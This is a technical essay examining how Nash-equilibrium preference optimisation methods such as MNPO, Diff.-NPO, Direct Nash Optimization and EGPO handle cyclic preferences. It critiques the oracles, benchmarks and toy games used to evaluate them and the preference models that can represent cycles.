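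Chance is a less likely explanation, at least for the judging. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three judges and reported averages over three runs, but they don't specify whether they repeated the training or only the judging. MNPO beat INPO by 4.8 points with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini. It also won by about 1.5 points when training started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The improvement seems real, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

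Newer training data may explain part of MNPO's lead over DPO and SimPO. Wu and colleagues classify both baselines as offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of responses, whereas MNPO generated new responses in its later rounds. If they ran the baselines offline, the comparison can't separate the effect of the game from that of the newer data.

Some of the other reported gains are on tests that don't measure preferences. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with definite answers, MNPO scored 3.33% and all the baselines scored zero. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is one correct answer, which is weak evidence for the superior mathematical reasoning that Wu and colleagues infer from it.

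Cycles between policies, which a scalar reward model does not rule out, remain a possible explanation. A method that trains against several old checkpoints might cope better with cycles than one that trains against only the latest. However, Wu and colleagues don't report the win rates between checkpoints that could reveal a cycle.

Wu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their experiments rely on rewards. They reply that MNPO can use rewards as "auxiliary guidance", while the structure of the game still lets it handle non-transitive preferences. This is a fair description of the algorithm, which only needs a winner and a loser for each pair and could get them from a person or a pairwise preference model. In the experiments, though, reward models supplied all the preference labels, so the rewards were not auxiliary. The algorithm's flexibility is a good reason to test it with another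 oracle, but it doesn't predict the result of that test. Wu and colleagues list the oracle's accuracy as a limit on performance, and an oracle that can't express cycles similarly limits what a policy can learn about them.

A study can avoid this problem by varying the oracle as well as the algorithm. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* trains a reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same base model on the same data. The two differ only in architecture, so comparing them isolates the effect of the oracle. The paper also includes a baseline that ranks responses by their average win rate under the pairwise model, and comparing against this baseline isolates the effect of computing an equilibrium. MNPO's experiments include neither comparison.

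### One reward model for each player

Wu and colleagues also tested a version of MNPO intended for heterogeneous preferences. It trains three policies at once and gives each its own scalar reward model: ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 or Athene-RM-8B. With a shared oracle, two players' win rates against each other always add up to 100%. With separate oracles, they may not. If player 1's reward model favours long answers and player 2's favours short ones, player 1 can write long answers, player 2 can write short ones, and each wins every contest according to its own oracle. Their win rates then add up to 200%, so the game is no longer constant-sum. The proof that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium depends on the constant sum, and Wu and colleagues state that it does not cover this version.

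Each player in the algorithm generates its own pairs of responses, and its own reward model labels them, so the labels each player learns from fit a ranking. Three reward models can disagree in a way that produces a cycle in their majority vote, but the algorithm never takes a vote.

With scalar oracles, the players also have little to compete over, because without a KL penalty each could maximise its own reward and ignore the other two. The practical loss still connects them, because it trains each policy relative to the probabilities the others assign. This may help by spreading information from the three reward models, much as averaging several models often helps.

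The benchmark results were mixed. The three policies scored 57.63, 56.01 and 59.64 on AlpacaEval, an average of 57.8, compared with 57.27 for the version with one reward model. All three scored one to two points lower than that version on Arena-Hard and higher on MT-Bench. In another ablation, moving from two players to three raised the AlpacaEval scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points. Adding the third player also added a third reward model, so the ablation can't separate the effect of another opponent from that of another source of labels. A control with three players that all use ArmoRM would separate the two effects.

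Wu and colleagues conclude that their results show multiplayer methods better capture heterogeneous human preferences. However, the only disagreement in their training signal was among three reward models, and a single language model judged the outcome. Testing whether the methods capture differences between people would require measuring how well the trained model serves different groups.

### Averaged ranks and majority votes

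*Towards General Preference Alignment* uses rock-paper-scissors to argue against the Bradley-Terry model. Its method, Diff.-NPO, trains each version of an image generator against the previous one. For each prompt, the current version produces eight images, and five automatic scorers each rank them. Three (PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward) predict which images people will prefer, CLIP measures how well an image matches the prompt, and Aesthetic Score rates its visual appeal. The images with the best and worst average ranks across the five scorers become the winner and loser of a training pair.

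Each scorer is transitive, but a group of them need not be. For example, three scorers could rank three images in the same way as the three people in the first section.

| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Image B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Majority votes on the three pairs form the same cycle as before. Rank averaging turns this cycle into a three-way tie, so the tie-breaking rule determines which image wins. More generally, averaging gives each image in a batch one number, so the labels from a single batch cannot form a cycle.

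An image's average rank also depends on which other images are present. In the three-colour example from the first section, with scorers in place of people, two rank red over green over blue and three rank blue over red over green. Red has an average rank of 1.6, blue 1.8 and green 2.6, so red comes first. If green is removed, blue averages 1.4 and red 1.6, so blue comes first, although no scorer's ordering of red and blue has changed. A majority vote puts blue ahead of red in both cases.

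This dependence means that cycles can reappear across batches. An image's average rank is one plus the average number of images that a scorer places above it. Ordering images by average rank is therefore the same as ordering them by their win rate against the other images, with a randomly chosen scorer as the oracle. Those other images are samples from the current model, so this is the win rate that Nash self-play is supposed to use.

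Suppose a batch contains B, C and two identical copies of A that share their ranks. C has the best average rank at 2.33, followed by A at 2.5 and B at 2.67. If B is duplicated instead, A comes first, and if C is duplicated, B comes first. The labels would then push a model that drifts towards A towards C, then B, then A again. Diff.-NPO could in principle respond to a cycle among its scorers, but MNPO could not with ArmoRM as its only scorer.

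*Towards General Preference Alignment* does not report whether the five scorers ever produced such a cycle, but the training procedure already generates the data needed to check. Eight images form 56 groups of three, and the five rankings determine the majority preference for every pair, so the cycles can be counted directly.

The evaluation used the same five scorers as the training. On test prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images, Diff.-NPO's images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 model in 78.5% of comparisons on average. An online version of DPO, which also trained on newly generated images, achieved 74.8%. With the larger SDXL model, the figures were 77.7% and 74.2%. Diff.-NPO therefore did better than online DPO on the scorers used to train it, but people might not agree with those scorers.

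The same problem affects a comparison with human labels. DPO trained on the fixed Pick-a-Pic data, whose labels record people's actual choices, averaged only 65.1% with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scorers did not label those data, so one would expect them to favour the models trained on their own rankings. Only human judges could settle whether the scorers' labels also produced images that people like more.

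One setting in Diff.-NPO controls how strongly training ties the new model to the original model rather than to the previous version. When the tie is entirely to the original, Diff.-NPO becomes online DPO. Giving the two ties equal weight raises the ImageReward score on Pick-a-Pic from 0.69 to 0.89 and also improves PickScore, HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score. Both runs used the same labelling procedure, so the gain over online DPO came from changing the regularisation.

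### How other methods obtained their labels

The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which uses ratings in place of win rates, is harder to classify. In the experiments in *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo acted as the oracle. For each prompt, it received six responses together, five from the model in training and one that GPT-4-Turbo had written earlier, and scored each on a six-point scale. Rosset and colleagues describe it as a "best-effort general preference model" because it could compare the responses side by side.

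Even so, the six scores for each prompt form an ordinary ranking. Rosset and colleagues built training pairs from the gaps between these scores. A winner had to score 5 or 6, and a loser at least two points less, or one point less if the winner came from the model in training. Each round used different prompts, so GPT-4-Turbo rated the responses to a given prompt only once, and no cycle could arise between rounds either.

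Presenting the responses together may still have affected their scores. The average score for GPT-4-Turbo's own answers fell from 4.99 in the first round to 4.62 and then 4.59, although it had written them all in advance. Rosset and colleagues call this curious and don't know the cause. The answers may have looked worse beside those of an improving model, but the change of prompts between rounds could also have contributed. If scores depend on the other responses present, rating the same response alongside different ones could produce cycles, as it can with averaged ranks.

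Software can also determine the oracle, because many researchers run published methods through shared libraries. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, includes an implementation of Nash-MD, the original Nash learning algorithm. An earlier version of its *Nash-MD Trainer* documentation page used PairRM, a small model that compares two responses jointly, and listed a scalar reward model as an alternative. By August 2026 the page no longer included the option to supply a pairwise judge. Its example now loads a reward model with a single output, although the page still quotes the original abstract, which describes a preference model that takes two responses. A researcher who follows the example may not notice that the oracle can't produce a cycle.

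The table compares these cases with the original Nash-MD experiment.

| Method | Claim about preferences | Training oracle | Evaluator | Could responses form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, original experiment | Finds the Nash policy for general preferences | Pairwise preference model | PaLM 2 | Yes |
| Nash-MD in TRL, earlier example | Same | PairRM, a pairwise model | None reported | Yes |
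| Nash-MD in TRL, August 2026 | Same | One scalar reward model | None reported | No |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Optimises preferences that may be cyclic | GPT-4-Turbo, which scored six responses seen together | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | No, because it scored each prompt's responses once |
| MNPO, main version | Accommodates non-transitive preferences | ArmoRM, a scalar reward model | GPT-5-mini | No |
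| MNPO, heterogeneous version | Also aligns with conflicting evaluators | Three scalar reward models, one per player | GPT-5-mini | No, for any player |
| Diff.-NPO | Avoids the assumption of transitivity | Average rank across five scorers | The same five scorers | Not within a batch, but possible across batches |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the oracle could represent a cycle. A pairwise model trained on transitive data may still be transitive in practice.

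### What a scalar oracle can test

Scalar oracles are useful because they take little compute to run and are consistent, and because experimenters can work out the correct result in advance, at least for a small set of responses. If a Nash method ends up with low-scoring responses under such an oracle, the problem must be in its optimisation or regularisation.

Developers rarely know whether their data contain cycles, so they also need to know whether a game-based method does harm when preferences are transitive. The results from Wu and colleagues are reassuring. MNPO improved on its starting model on all three preference benchmarks, and its average on seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense rose slightly, from 70.3 to 71.1. SPPO's lower score on Arena-Hard shows that this outcome isn't guaranteed. A more direct test would compare the average ArmoRM score of each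 trained model with that of a reward-maximising policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

Rosset and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Orca-2.5 for three rounds. Its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval, without correction for length, rose from 7.0% to 25.0%. When they shuffled the training pairs from all three rounds and trained the original model on them in one pass, it reached only 18.3%. This suggests that a model learns more from its own recent responses than from the same data in a random order, although the shuffled version did better on the smaller MT-Bench test.

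Rosset and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train only on clear comparisons. They trained one model with DPO on all 63,000 pairs in a public dataset and another on the 42,000 pairs with a large gap in scores. The model trained on fewer pairs won 11.6% of its comparisons, and the other won 9.6%. This experiment is about how to use noisy labels and does not test whether preferences are cyclic.

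Scalar oracles can also reveal a mismatch between a loss function and the labels it receives. INPO uses a squared loss that pushes the change in the log-odds of the winner over the loser towards a fixed margin m. Suppose y beats y′ with probability p, and the label is drawn at random with that probability. If h is the change in the log-odds of y over y′, the expected loss is

p(h − m)² + (1 − p)(h + m)²

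This is smallest when h = m(2p − 1). A sure win gives a change of m, a 60% preference gives 0.2m, and an even contest gives no change. *Towards General Preference Alignment* points out that most implementations always make the higher-scoring response the winner instead of drawing labels at random. In effect, p is 1 for every pair, so a 51% preference has the same target as a 99% preference. Diff.-NPO uses a logistic loss instead. Replacing it with the squared loss lowered win rates substantially, for example from 60.3% to 54.8% as scored by CLIP. This is evidence about training on ranked images, whether or not the rankings come from cyclic preferences.

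Stability is the property that tests with a scalar oracle are most likely to overstate. Rosset and colleagues prove that each exact update of their algorithm produces a policy that beats the previous one by at least a constant times the KL divergence between the two, which they call monotonic improvement. If preferences are cyclic, however, a series of such improvements can make no overall progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always switches to whatever beats their last choice returns to the start after three steps.

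The algorithm takes smaller steps than this, but the problem remains. Each update multiplies the probability of a response by an exponential of its win rate against the current policy. In the same game, the Nash policy gives the three responses equal probability, which maximizes the product of their probabilities. Every update lowers this product unless the probabilities are already equal, so the policy moves further from the Nash policy each time. Only the average over many rounds approaches it. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns this average and that deploying a mixture of all the checkpoints is unrealistic. They propose deploying the checkpoint that does best on validation data.

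With a scalar oracle this shortcut is harmless. The top response has the highest win rate against any policy, so its probability rises relative to every other response in every round, and the latest checkpoint of an exact run approaches the Nash policy. The same training procedure can therefore converge on scalar labels but cycle when the labels are cyclic. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can dampen the cycling, and MNPO's use of several old checkpoints might do so too. Three successful rounds with ArmoRM can't show whether it does, because ArmoRM's preferences would not have caused cycling anyway.

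## Experiments with cycles built in

Researchers can test how a method handles cyclic preferences by writing the preference oracle themselves, so that they know where the cycles are. If the game is small enough, they can also calculate the Nash policy and check how close training comes to it. Several papers have tested training algorithms this way, and the Nash methods mostly did well. Others have added cycles to a dataset to see whether a preference model can learn them. One model learned them perfectly, but it is less clear whether the cycles resembled people's actual preferences.

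### Measuring exploitability

The first section described exploitability as how far the best opponent can push a policy's win rate below one half. Tiapkin and colleagues first adjust the win rate for the KL penalties that the two players pay:

P_β(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β × KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

exploitability of π = ½ − (the lowest P_β(π beats π′) over all opponents π′)

Exploitability is never negative, because an opponent can always copy π and score exactly one half. It is zero only for the Nash policy of the penalised game. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) instead reports the duality gap, the best result any opponent achieves against π minus the worst result π gets against any opponent. Because the game is symmetric, this gap is exactly twice the exploitability.

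The penalty makes the best opponent easy to find. As in the second section, the best reply to π multiplies the reference probability of each response y by exp(P(y beats π)/β) and rescales. Substituting this reply into the definition gives

exploitability of π = β × log Σ π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π)/β) + β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ½

The sum runs over every possible response, so a researcher can calculate it for a game with 10 or 100 responses but not for a language model, which can produce far too many to list. This is a good reason to study the algorithms in small games. When Tiapkin and colleagues moved on to a language model, they could only report its win rates against a few other trained models, and a stronger opponent might exist.

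Even if a policy has zero exploitability in the penalised game, an opponent may beat it more than half the time if the extra wins require a large enough KL divergence from the reference policy. When the reference policy is uniform over n responses, that divergence is at most log n, so no opponent can beat the Nash policy more than ½ + β log n of the time. With 100 responses and β = 0.01, the limit is 54.6%. A small penalty therefore changes the game only slightly, but with a large one, a policy that is easy to beat can still have zero exploitability.

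### Rock-paper-scissors from an unequal start

The smallest test from Tiapkin and colleagues is rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.01. The reference policy plays rock 61% of the time, scissors 33% and paper 6%. An opponent that always plays paper beats it about 64% of the time. Solving the equilibrium condition from the second section gives a penalised Nash policy that plays each option within two percentage points of one third of the time.

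Starting from an unequal mixture makes this test more informative. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons gives rock, paper and scissors the same reward, so reward maximisation leaves the policy at the reference. If the reference were an equal mixture, it would already be the solution, and the test couldn't distinguish Nash learning from standard RLHF. With the unequal start, standard RLHF would stay at a policy that loses to paper 64% of the time. Tiapkin and colleagues didn't include this baseline, but the arithmetic leaves little doubt about its result.

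They compared three algorithms that all aim for the Nash policy. Online IPO trains on fresh pairs of the policy's own responses, using a squared loss similar to INPO's, and amounts to plain self-play. EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, adds a trial step to self-play:

trial(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ) × exp(η × P(y beats π))

new(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ) × exp(η × P(y beats trial))

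Here η is the step size. The first line alone is a self-play update. EGPO uses it only to predict the next policy, then updates the original policy against that prediction. In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, close to the equal mixture and with η = 1, each self-play update moves the policy about 4% further from the Nash policy, while each EGPO update moves it about 4% closer.

The third algorithm, Nash Prox, is Tiapkin and colleagues' own. It keeps the policy close to both the reference and a moving average of the policy's past parameters, which slows the circling.

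EGPO and Nash Prox both followed steadier paths than Online IPO. EGPO did better early in training, and Nash Prox did better later. All three sometimes became more exploitable during training. This is consistent with Tiapkin and colleagues' theory, in which the latest policy from plain self-play is guaranteed to converge only if the KL penalty is strong enough. Their proof for the proximal version, on which they based Nash Prox, doesn't need that condition.

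### Random games

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on games with no designed structure. For each pair of responses, they drew the probability that one beats the other from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They used 10 responses when the policy had a separate parameter for each response, and 100 when a small neural network produced the policy.

In such games, a given response beats each of the nine others with probability one half, so it beats all nine with probability 1/512. The chance that any of the ten is a Condorcet winner is 10/512, or about 2%. In the other 98% of games, a cycle affects which response is best, unlike the harmless cycle in the second section. With 100 responses, there is almost never a Condorcet winner.

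The clearest results come from the ten-response games, in which the algorithms used exact win rates. EGPO's duality gap shrank by a roughly constant factor with each update, as its theory predicts. Its lead over the other methods was greatest at β = 0.01. With a stronger penalty, plain self-play did about as well. Nash-MD levelled off at a higher gap, which agrees with the theorem Munos and colleagues proved for it. A more practical version of Nash-MD, which takes ordinary policy-gradient steps, converged only when β was large. Zhou and colleagues used the TRL library's implementation of this version in their language model experiments, so the weakness could affect developers who rely on that library.

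EGPO's guarantee also weakens quickly as the penalty β shrinks and the penalised game approaches the original. The bound on the policy's KL divergence from the Nash policy is multiplied by 1 − ηβ at each update, where η is the step size. At β = 0.01, Zhou and colleagues used a step size of 0.02, so the bound halves about every 3,500 updates. At β = 0.001, they used a step size of 0.0002, so halving takes about 3.5 million updates. Actual progress can be faster than the bound.

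Tiapkin and colleagues set a harder task, in which a neural network must solve a different game each time. The network receives a random 2×2 matrix Θ, which plays the role of a prompt, and outputs a probability for each of 100 responses. The preferences are

P(y beats y′) = σ(A(y, y′) − A(y′, y)), where A = UΘVᵀ

U and V are fixed random matrices that each assign two numbers to every response. If Θ were a single number, this would be the two-number formula that Bertrand and colleagues proposed as an alternative to Elo. With Θ as a 2×2 matrix, it amounts to the sum of two such formulas.

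Tiapkin and colleagues point out that no Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences. This doesn't prove they are cyclic, since the second section gave transitive preferences that don't fit either. But the random construction makes cycles practically certain. For a given prompt, each response has an even chance of beating each of the other 99, independently of the rest. The chance that some response beats all the others is 100/2⁹⁹, less than one in 10²⁷.

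Tiapkin and colleagues used β = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, and averaged the results over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox reached lower exploitability than Online IPO, Online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO. Online DPO diverged, and they say this is because it isn't designed to solve the game. That makes sense, because DPO relies on implicit scores, and the scores that best fit cyclic preferences change as the policy changes. This result is the most direct evidence here for the optimisation claim, because a method built on scalar rewards failed on cyclic preferences that a Nash method handled.

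The two papers reach different conclusions about EGPO. In Tiapkin and colleagues' game, EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training. One likely reason is that EGPO's theory covers a policy with a separate parameter for each response, and Zhou and colleagues' clearest results come from that setting. Their neural network tests were also simpler, because the network took only random noise as input and had one game to solve. In Tiapkin and colleagues' harder task, the network uses the same weights for many games, so an update that helps in one can hurt in another.

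Tuning may also have affected the results. Tiapkin and colleagues searched over learning rates for every baseline, but Nash Prox has additional settings for its moving average. Their ablation suggests that the results weren't very sensitive to the main setting of the moving-average schedule, which makes tuning less of a concern. Still, each paper's method won that paper's own test, so the ranking of the best algorithms remains uncertain. There is stronger evidence that plain self-play becomes unreliable under cyclic preferences when the penalty is weak.

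### Cycles from groups of people

Swamy and colleagues built a cycle from groups of people, in a game with three options. Each group cares about only one pair.

| Group | Share of the population | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Option 2 over option 3 |
| 2 | b | Option 3 over option 1 |
| 3 | c | Option 1 over option 2 |

Whatever the sizes of the groups, option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3 and option 3 beats option 1. The Nash policy plays the three options with probabilities a, b and c, so if the groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, it plays option 1 half the time, even though the largest group has no opinion about option 1. That group's preferences make option 2 beat option 3 by a wide margin, which makes option 3 a risky choice, and only option 1 beats option 2.

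Swamy and colleagues trained a policy by self-play for 50 million steps and recorded its average choices over the whole run. For several combinations of group sizes, these averages matched the Nash probabilities almost exactly. This agrees with their theorem. Like the theorem of Rosset and colleagues, it concerns only the average, so the final policy may not have mixed the options correctly.

A second experiment uses a simulated four-legged robot. The oracle compares where two runs end. A run loses to one whose endpoint is up to 45 degrees ahead of its own, measured around the starting point. Distance from the starting point also counts, until a run passes 10 units. The code weights direction at 0.7 and distance at 0.3.

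As Swamy and colleagues describe the rule, two runs tie on direction if they end more than 45 degrees apart. A cycle among equally distant runs therefore needs at least nine runs spaced around the circle, and no three of them form a cycle. The shortcut in the second section would miss such a cycle because it checks only triples, which is valid only when there are no ties.

Swamy and colleagues could not calculate the exact Nash policy here, but the symmetry of the rule implies that the Nash policy spreads its runs evenly around the circle and keeps a minimum distance from the centre. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles with a radius of about 10. On average, this matches the Nash policy, but the circling suggests that the trained policy favoured a particular direction at any given moment, so an opponent slightly ahead of it would have won. The practical version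 of the algorithm returns the single checkpoint that does best on validation data, and that checkpoint could be far from the average.

The distance part of the code also departs from the theory, in which one run's gain is the other's loss. If both runs end beyond the threshold, both receive full credit for distance. This probably did little harm, since it mainly rewards the robot for staying outside the circle.

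Neither experiment included a reward model as a baseline. Swamy and colleagues compared self-play with a reward model on other control tasks, and self-play often did better, but the underlying preferences were transitive, so these results aren't evidence about cycles. In one set of tasks, the oracle favoured the run with the higher true reward but flipped some of its verdicts at random. Self-play tolerated a flip probability about 0.1 higher than the reward model did before its performance fell by a similar amount. In another task, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while staying below a limit in the last quarter of the run. Each run still had a single overall score, so the runs could be ranked without cycles. The reward model performed poorly because it scored each moment separately and couldn't represent a rule about the run as a whole.

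### Preference models that can represent a cycle

The experiments so far gave the algorithms direct access to the oracle. In practice, developers usually have to learn preferences from data, which requires a model that can represent cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which turns each response into a vector instead of a single number. In its simplest form, the vector has two coordinates, and the model compares responses A and B by the formula

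log-odds that A beats B = A₁B₂ − A₂B₁

This is Bertrand and colleagues' formula again, but a language model produces the coordinates from the text of the prompt and the response. Each response can be pictured as an arrow in a plane, and A beats B if B's arrow points less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle, and if each has length one, each response beats the next about 70% of the time.

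If the second coordinate is the same constant c for every response, the log-odds become c(A₁ − B₁), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Larger vectors combine several planes, and the model learns how much weight to give each plane for a given prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that the formula can represent any set of pairwise preferences with enough coordinates.

The formula compares vectors through a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the result. The probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A therefore always add to one. A pairwise model that processes both responses together doesn't guarantee this, and its preference may change when the order does. The vector model also processes each response only once, while a pairwise model has to process every pair.

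*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* identifies a limitation of this design. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer and three flawed ones that beat each other in a cycle. With two coordinates, the model can't represent both the cycle and the correct answer's wins over all three. The flawed answers' arrows must spread around the full circle, but the correct answer can only beat arrows within half a turn of its own in one direction. The paper proves that four coordinates are enough for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is a cycle to which the model can't add a response that beats every member.

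The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gets around this by adding an ordinary reward:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B)

Here c(A, B) is the score from the General Preference Model. Each vector has length one, so this score is bounded for a given prompt. A large enough reward therefore lets the correct answer beat everything in the cycle. The implementation limits rewards to a fixed range, so this works only if the range is wide enough.

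The two parts are less separate than their names suggest. For the vector part to be purely cyclic, its average over all opponents must be zero for every response. The paper obtains this by assuming that the vectors spread evenly over a sphere and so average to zero. Giving every vector the same length doesn't ensure an even spread, because the vectors could all point in similar directions, and the training loss contains no term that enforces it. Let m be the average vector, and write c(v, w) for the score between any two vectors. Then for responses with vectors v and w,

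c(v, w) = c(v, m) − c(w, m) + c(v − m, w − m)

The first two terms on the right are a difference between two scores, as in an ordinary reward model. Unless they vanish, part of the "cyclic" component ranks the responses. If removing this component makes the model less accurate, the drop in accuracy may therefore come from losing transitive information rather than cycles.

### Teaching models a planted cycle

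Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles that they built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-generated ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of responses to the same prompt in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A after another change of criterion. They labelled each pair according to the criterion that completed the cycle. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. They trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model.

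| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry accuracy | General Preference Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

If a test covers all three pairs in each cycle, a scalar reward model can score at most 66.7%, because any strict ranking of three responses gets either one or two of the three comparisons right. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the ranking A, B, C predicts the first two results correctly and the third wrongly. Randomly chosen rankings average 50%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry scores are much closer to 66.7% than to 50%, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that any Bradley-Terry reward model behaves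 like a random guess on cyclic data.

A scalar model's maximum accuracy is higher when the data also include a response that beats all three members of the cycle. The four responses make six pairs. The model can correctly order all three pairs that include the dominant response and two of the three pairs in the cycle, for a maximum of five out of six, or 83.3%. A General Preference Model with two coordinates has the same maximum because, if it reproduces the whole cycle, the dominant response can beat at most two of the cycle's three members.

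*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compared the General Preference Model with the hybrid on data from UltraFeedback that mixed cyclic and transitive preferences. The hybrid learned faster and was more accurate, as expected from its design. On a test with one dominant response and one cycle of three, a scalar reward can reach at most 83.3% accuracy, so only a higher score would show that a model had learned something a scalar reward couldn't express.

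The perfect scores in the first test also depend on how Zhang and colleagues separated training from testing. They report accuracy "on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs", but a cycle of three has only three pairs, so it's hard to see how this could test generalisation. If a model is trained on A beating B and B beating C, then tested on A and C, nothing in the training pairs implies that C wins. A Bradley-Terry model that had learned both training pairs would get every test pair wrong. The Bradley-Terry model actually scored around 62%, which suggests that the test covered much the same comparisons as the training. If the test pairs were just the training pairs in reverse order, the General Preference Model's symmetry would guarantee the same predicted winners.

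The test prompts and responses were in the training data. Training also made 50 passes over a few hundred examples, so a model with two billion parameters could have memorised the answers. The result still supports part of the representation claim, because a scalar model can't fit a cycle however long it trains. But a perfect score on responses from the training data doesn't show that a model can recognise a cycle among new ones.

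### Changing the criterion between pairs

The labels have a further problem, which is that they may not describe anybody's preferences. Suppose three responses receive these ratings out of five.

| | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Response B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Response C | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness and C beats A on helpfulness, so these responses could form a cycle under the procedure above, but only because the experimenter changes the criterion from one pair to the next. A has the highest average rating, and if three people each cared about a different criterion, two would prefer A to B and two would prefer A to C. A person who cared mostly about helpfulness might choose C, but anyone who applied the same weights to every comparison would rank the responses consistently.

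People may sometimes judge different pairs by different criteria too. In the four-car example in the second section, buyers looked at fuel economy when the difference was large and at comfort otherwise. This rule could produce a cycle if small differences in fuel economy added up to a large one. But the rule would determine which criterion applied to each pair, whereas in the UltraFeedback datasets the experimenters selected criteria that completed a cycle. The number of cycles in those datasets is therefore not evidence of how common cycles are in real judgements.

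This matters less for the games that tested training algorithms, because an artificial oracle is enough to test the optimisation claim. Artificial labels are also enough for the representation claim if the only question is whether a model can fit them. They are misleading when a paper presents them as human preferences, as Zhang and colleagues do by describing accuracy on these datasets as the share of human preferences the model predicts correctly.

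Zhang and colleagues also present examples from UltraFeedback that are meant to show that cycles can occur without a change of criterion. A single criterion can't produce a cycle, because its ratings are numbers, but a fixed rule that combines several criteria can. If a judge always prefers the response that wins on more criteria, three criteria can produce a cycle in the same way as the three people in the first section. Researchers could apply such a rule to every set of responses in UltraFeedback and count the cycles, which would show how often they arise when the examples aren't chosen for containing them.

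## What standard benchmarks can register

Researchers usually compare preference models on public benchmarks that were not designed to contain cycles. The General Preference Model and the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which can both represent cycles, mostly score higher on these benchmarks than Bradley-Terry reward models. The papers that introduced them present the scores as evidence that this ability matters. But a benchmark can reveal a cycle only if it includes all the pairwise comparisons that make up the cycle, and the popular benchmarks don't.

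### Which comparisons can reveal a cycle

The comparisons for one prompt can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that the dataset compares. If the lines form no loop, a Bradley-Terry model can fit the data perfectly, whatever the labels are. Scores that reproduce every label can be found by giving any one response a zero and following the lines outwards. Each new response gets one point more than its neighbour if it won their comparison and one point less if it lost. No response can receive two conflicting scores, because there is only one route to each. The scores can also match preference probabilities exactly if each step is the log-odds that the new response wins, instead of one point.

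A loop of comparisons may or may not contain a preference cycle. The smallest loop consists of the three comparisons among three responses. The three labels can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random labels produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A single cycle among three responses may therefore be noise.

Datasets for reward models rarely contain loops of comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that developers typically compare each response only once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons, each between a separate pair. They contrast this with a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of competing models. There, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Those data could reveal a preference cycle among the models, but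 not among responses to a single prompt.

A model that can represent cycles could have an advantage even on a dataset that contains none. Suppose that on every prompt people preferred short answers to medium ones, medium to long, and long to short. A dataset with one random pair per prompt would contain no cycles, and scores chosen after seeing the labels would fit it. But a scalar reward model scores each new answer without regard to the answer it is paired with, so on average it could get at most two thirds of the comparisons right, while a pairwise model could get them all right. Hidden cycles are therefore one possible reason for a higher score on such a dataset, but the labels aren't enough to distinguish them from other reasons.

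### One right answer and three wrong ones

*RewardBench* (2024) is the simplest case. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and a model is correct if it ranks the chosen one higher. With only one pair per prompt, the labels can't form a cycle, so some scalar scoring would get every item right.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by adding more wrong answers. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of these domains (factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. A model has to pick the correct one, so guessing scores 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which uses only these five domains, counts 1,763 such cases.

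In the drawing, lines connect the correct response to each of the three incorrect ones but don't connect the incorrect ones to each other, so they form a star with no loop. The three incorrect responses might form a cycle, like the harmless one in the second section, but the benchmark has no labels for those pairs. Hidden cycles can't help here either, because scoring every correct response one and every incorrect response zero fits every label on every prompt. A preference model that places the correct response in a cycle with incorrect ones has made a mistake.

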